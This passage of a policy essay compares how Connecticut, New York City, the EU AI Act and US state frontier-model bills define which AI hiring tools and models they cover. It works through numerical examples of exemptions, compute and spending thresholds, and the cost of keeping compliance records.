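Connecticut's test is broader than New York City's. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) imposes duties if a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning that it "meaningfully alters the outcome". The act covers discipline and dismissal as well as hiring and promotion.

Suppose the Manhattan company's recruiters read every file, so that its formula describes the whole process. Two candidates reach the end:

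| | Software score (30%) | CV (35%) | Interview (35%) | Total | Average without the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 90 | 70 | 70 | 76 | 70 |
| Candidate D | 60 | 80 | 78 | 73.3 | 79 |

Candidate C gets the job, but Candidate D would have got it without the software. If every file is read, the company's lawyer would probably be right that New York City's law doesn't cover the tool. Under Connecticut's law, the score made a clearly meaningful change because it decided who got the job.

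An inspector could apply this test by removing the scores and counting how many results change. That seems more useful than asking which factor has the largest official weight. But the act doesn't require employers to keep the records needed for this check, and it excludes systems that employers use in an "incidental" way. It also doesn't define "meaningfully", so a lawyer can argue that a score didn't meaningfully alter the result, much as lawyers could once argue that it didn't outweigh the interview.

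Employers have less reason to make that argument because the act doesn't require a bias audit. From October 2027, they must give applicants written notice before the decision is made, and the notice must include the tool's trade name and the kinds of personal data it uses. An employer can't know in advance whose result the score will change, so it is safest to notify everyone.

In Connecticut, a vendor that marketed, configured or sold a tool to influence employment decisions must also give employers the information they need for the notices. An employer that calls the tool incidental may then have to explain why it bought a product sold for ranking candidates.

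Enforcement is weaker. Only the attorney general can enforce these provisions, and individuals can't sue under them. The attorney general may give an employer 60 days to correct violations that occur by the end of 2027, though the notice duties will have applied for only three months by then. Applicants who receive no notice will still have trouble telling whether the employer was exempt from giving one.

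In the same session, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), a separate bill, proposed an even broader definition that included any process that "assists in making" a decision. Such a test is hard to evade but could easily cover software that schedules interviews.

The EU AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, but Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its product is exempt because it poses no significant risk of harm. The exemption might cover software that performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard format. Systems that profile people are never exempt, so a provider would have trouble claiming the exemption for software that scores applicants.

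A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before it sells the product or puts it into service, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. The provider must also register the product in an EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed removing this duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Legislators kept it but reduced the information providers must submit. They wrote in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that registration was still "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

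This is the closest any of these laws comes to a remedy for null compliance. Outsiders can see from a database entry that someone has claimed an exemption and whom to ask about it, though the entry doesn't prove that the provider is right. The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules for hiring tools until December 2, 2027, so nobody knows yet how honestly providers will use the exemption. The provider's assessment may also miss what an employer does with the product, such as rejecting everyone whose CV the software fails to convert.

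### Better definitions and their costs

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Legislators could respond by setting several thresholds, such as one for compute and one for spending, and covering any developer that passes at least one of them.

If each trigger missed 20% of dangerous models and the misses were independent, a law that applied when either trigger was met would miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If each also wrongly caught 10% of harmless models, again independently, the law would catch 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of them. The actual benefit would be smaller, because an efficient developer uses less compute and also spends less, so its models could escape both triggers. A capability test would complement compute better, but companies would have to pay for testing just to learn whether the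 law covers them. The EU limits that problem by using compute for most cases and individual designation for the rest.

Triggers that name a technique are likely to become outdated. CSIS thinks New York's legislators probably dropped their clause on distilled models because it would have missed small, powerful models if developers found other ways to build them. That is a good reason not to rely on such a clause, but a weak reason to drop it without replacing it.

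A cheaper improvement would be to make companies record why they consider themselves exempt. The record should contain facts that an inspector can check, since a legal conclusion by itself adds little. An employer could name its software and state how many people applied and how many it rejected before anyone read their files. For the Manhattan company in the original example, those figures are 1,000 and 950, and an inspector would learn more from them than from the company's formula.

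The objection about small firms has some force here. If 5,000 employers each paid a lawyer $400 an hour for four hours, the records would cost $8 million, and many of those employers would have been exempt anyway. A short form without legal argument would cost much less, and the city could excuse employers that receive few applications.

The burden on frontier developers would be trivial. California could ask any company that trains a model with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to file its estimate of the total and explain what it counted. Developers that sell in Europe have to make this calculation anyway. CSIS reports that the research group Epoch AI was tracking about fifteen models in that range in May 2026. Even if the real number is several times higher, an official could read all the filings in a few days.

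*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a similar approach for safety assessments. A public taxonomy would reveal the choices behind a developer's safety claims, such as when it stopped testing, without dictating them. Leaving synthetic data out of a developer's compute total is also a choice of this kind.

Legislators could also look at the whole company instead of one model at a time. Michigan's H.B. 4668, as CSIS describes it, would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on its models over the previous 12 months. A company that trained five models with 6 × 10^25 operations each would have no frontier model under SB 53. But at the prices assumed earlier, the models would cost about $83 million each, or $417 million together, so the Michigan bill would cover the company. Dividing a project into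 smaller runs wouldn't help it avoid coverage. However, the bill would also cover a company that spends heavily on mediocre models.

The simplest way to avoid arguments about coverage is to name the companies. The White House accord of September 2026 applies to the companies that signed it, so nobody has to count operations to determine who is covered. But a company can decline to sign, and a list of today's leading companies will leave out new ones, so named commitments work better as a supplement to a law than as a replacement for it. Meta, for example, did not sign the EU's code of practice. The AI Act still applies to Meta, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information.

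Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either. CSIS cites a tracker of the voluntary safety commitments that 20 AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Among the leading developers, Anthropic got the best grade, a B–, and the others got a C or worse.

Giving a regulator the power to update the thresholds would solve California's problem of delay, but it depends more than the other remedies on trusting the agency. Companies would have to plan training runs under a limit that might change, and officials could raise or lower it, possibly for political reasons. In New York City, the Council left an agency to interpret the phrase "substantially assist or replace," and the agency narrowed it.

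Legislators can limit this discretion without giving up speed. They could let the regulator change the figure only once a year, within a fixed range, and after publishing its evidence. They could also keep the right to block a change, as the European Parliament and the member states can. The range would have to be fairly wide, since a rule that let the regulator do no more than halve the compute threshold each year would fall behind if Ho's central estimate is right.
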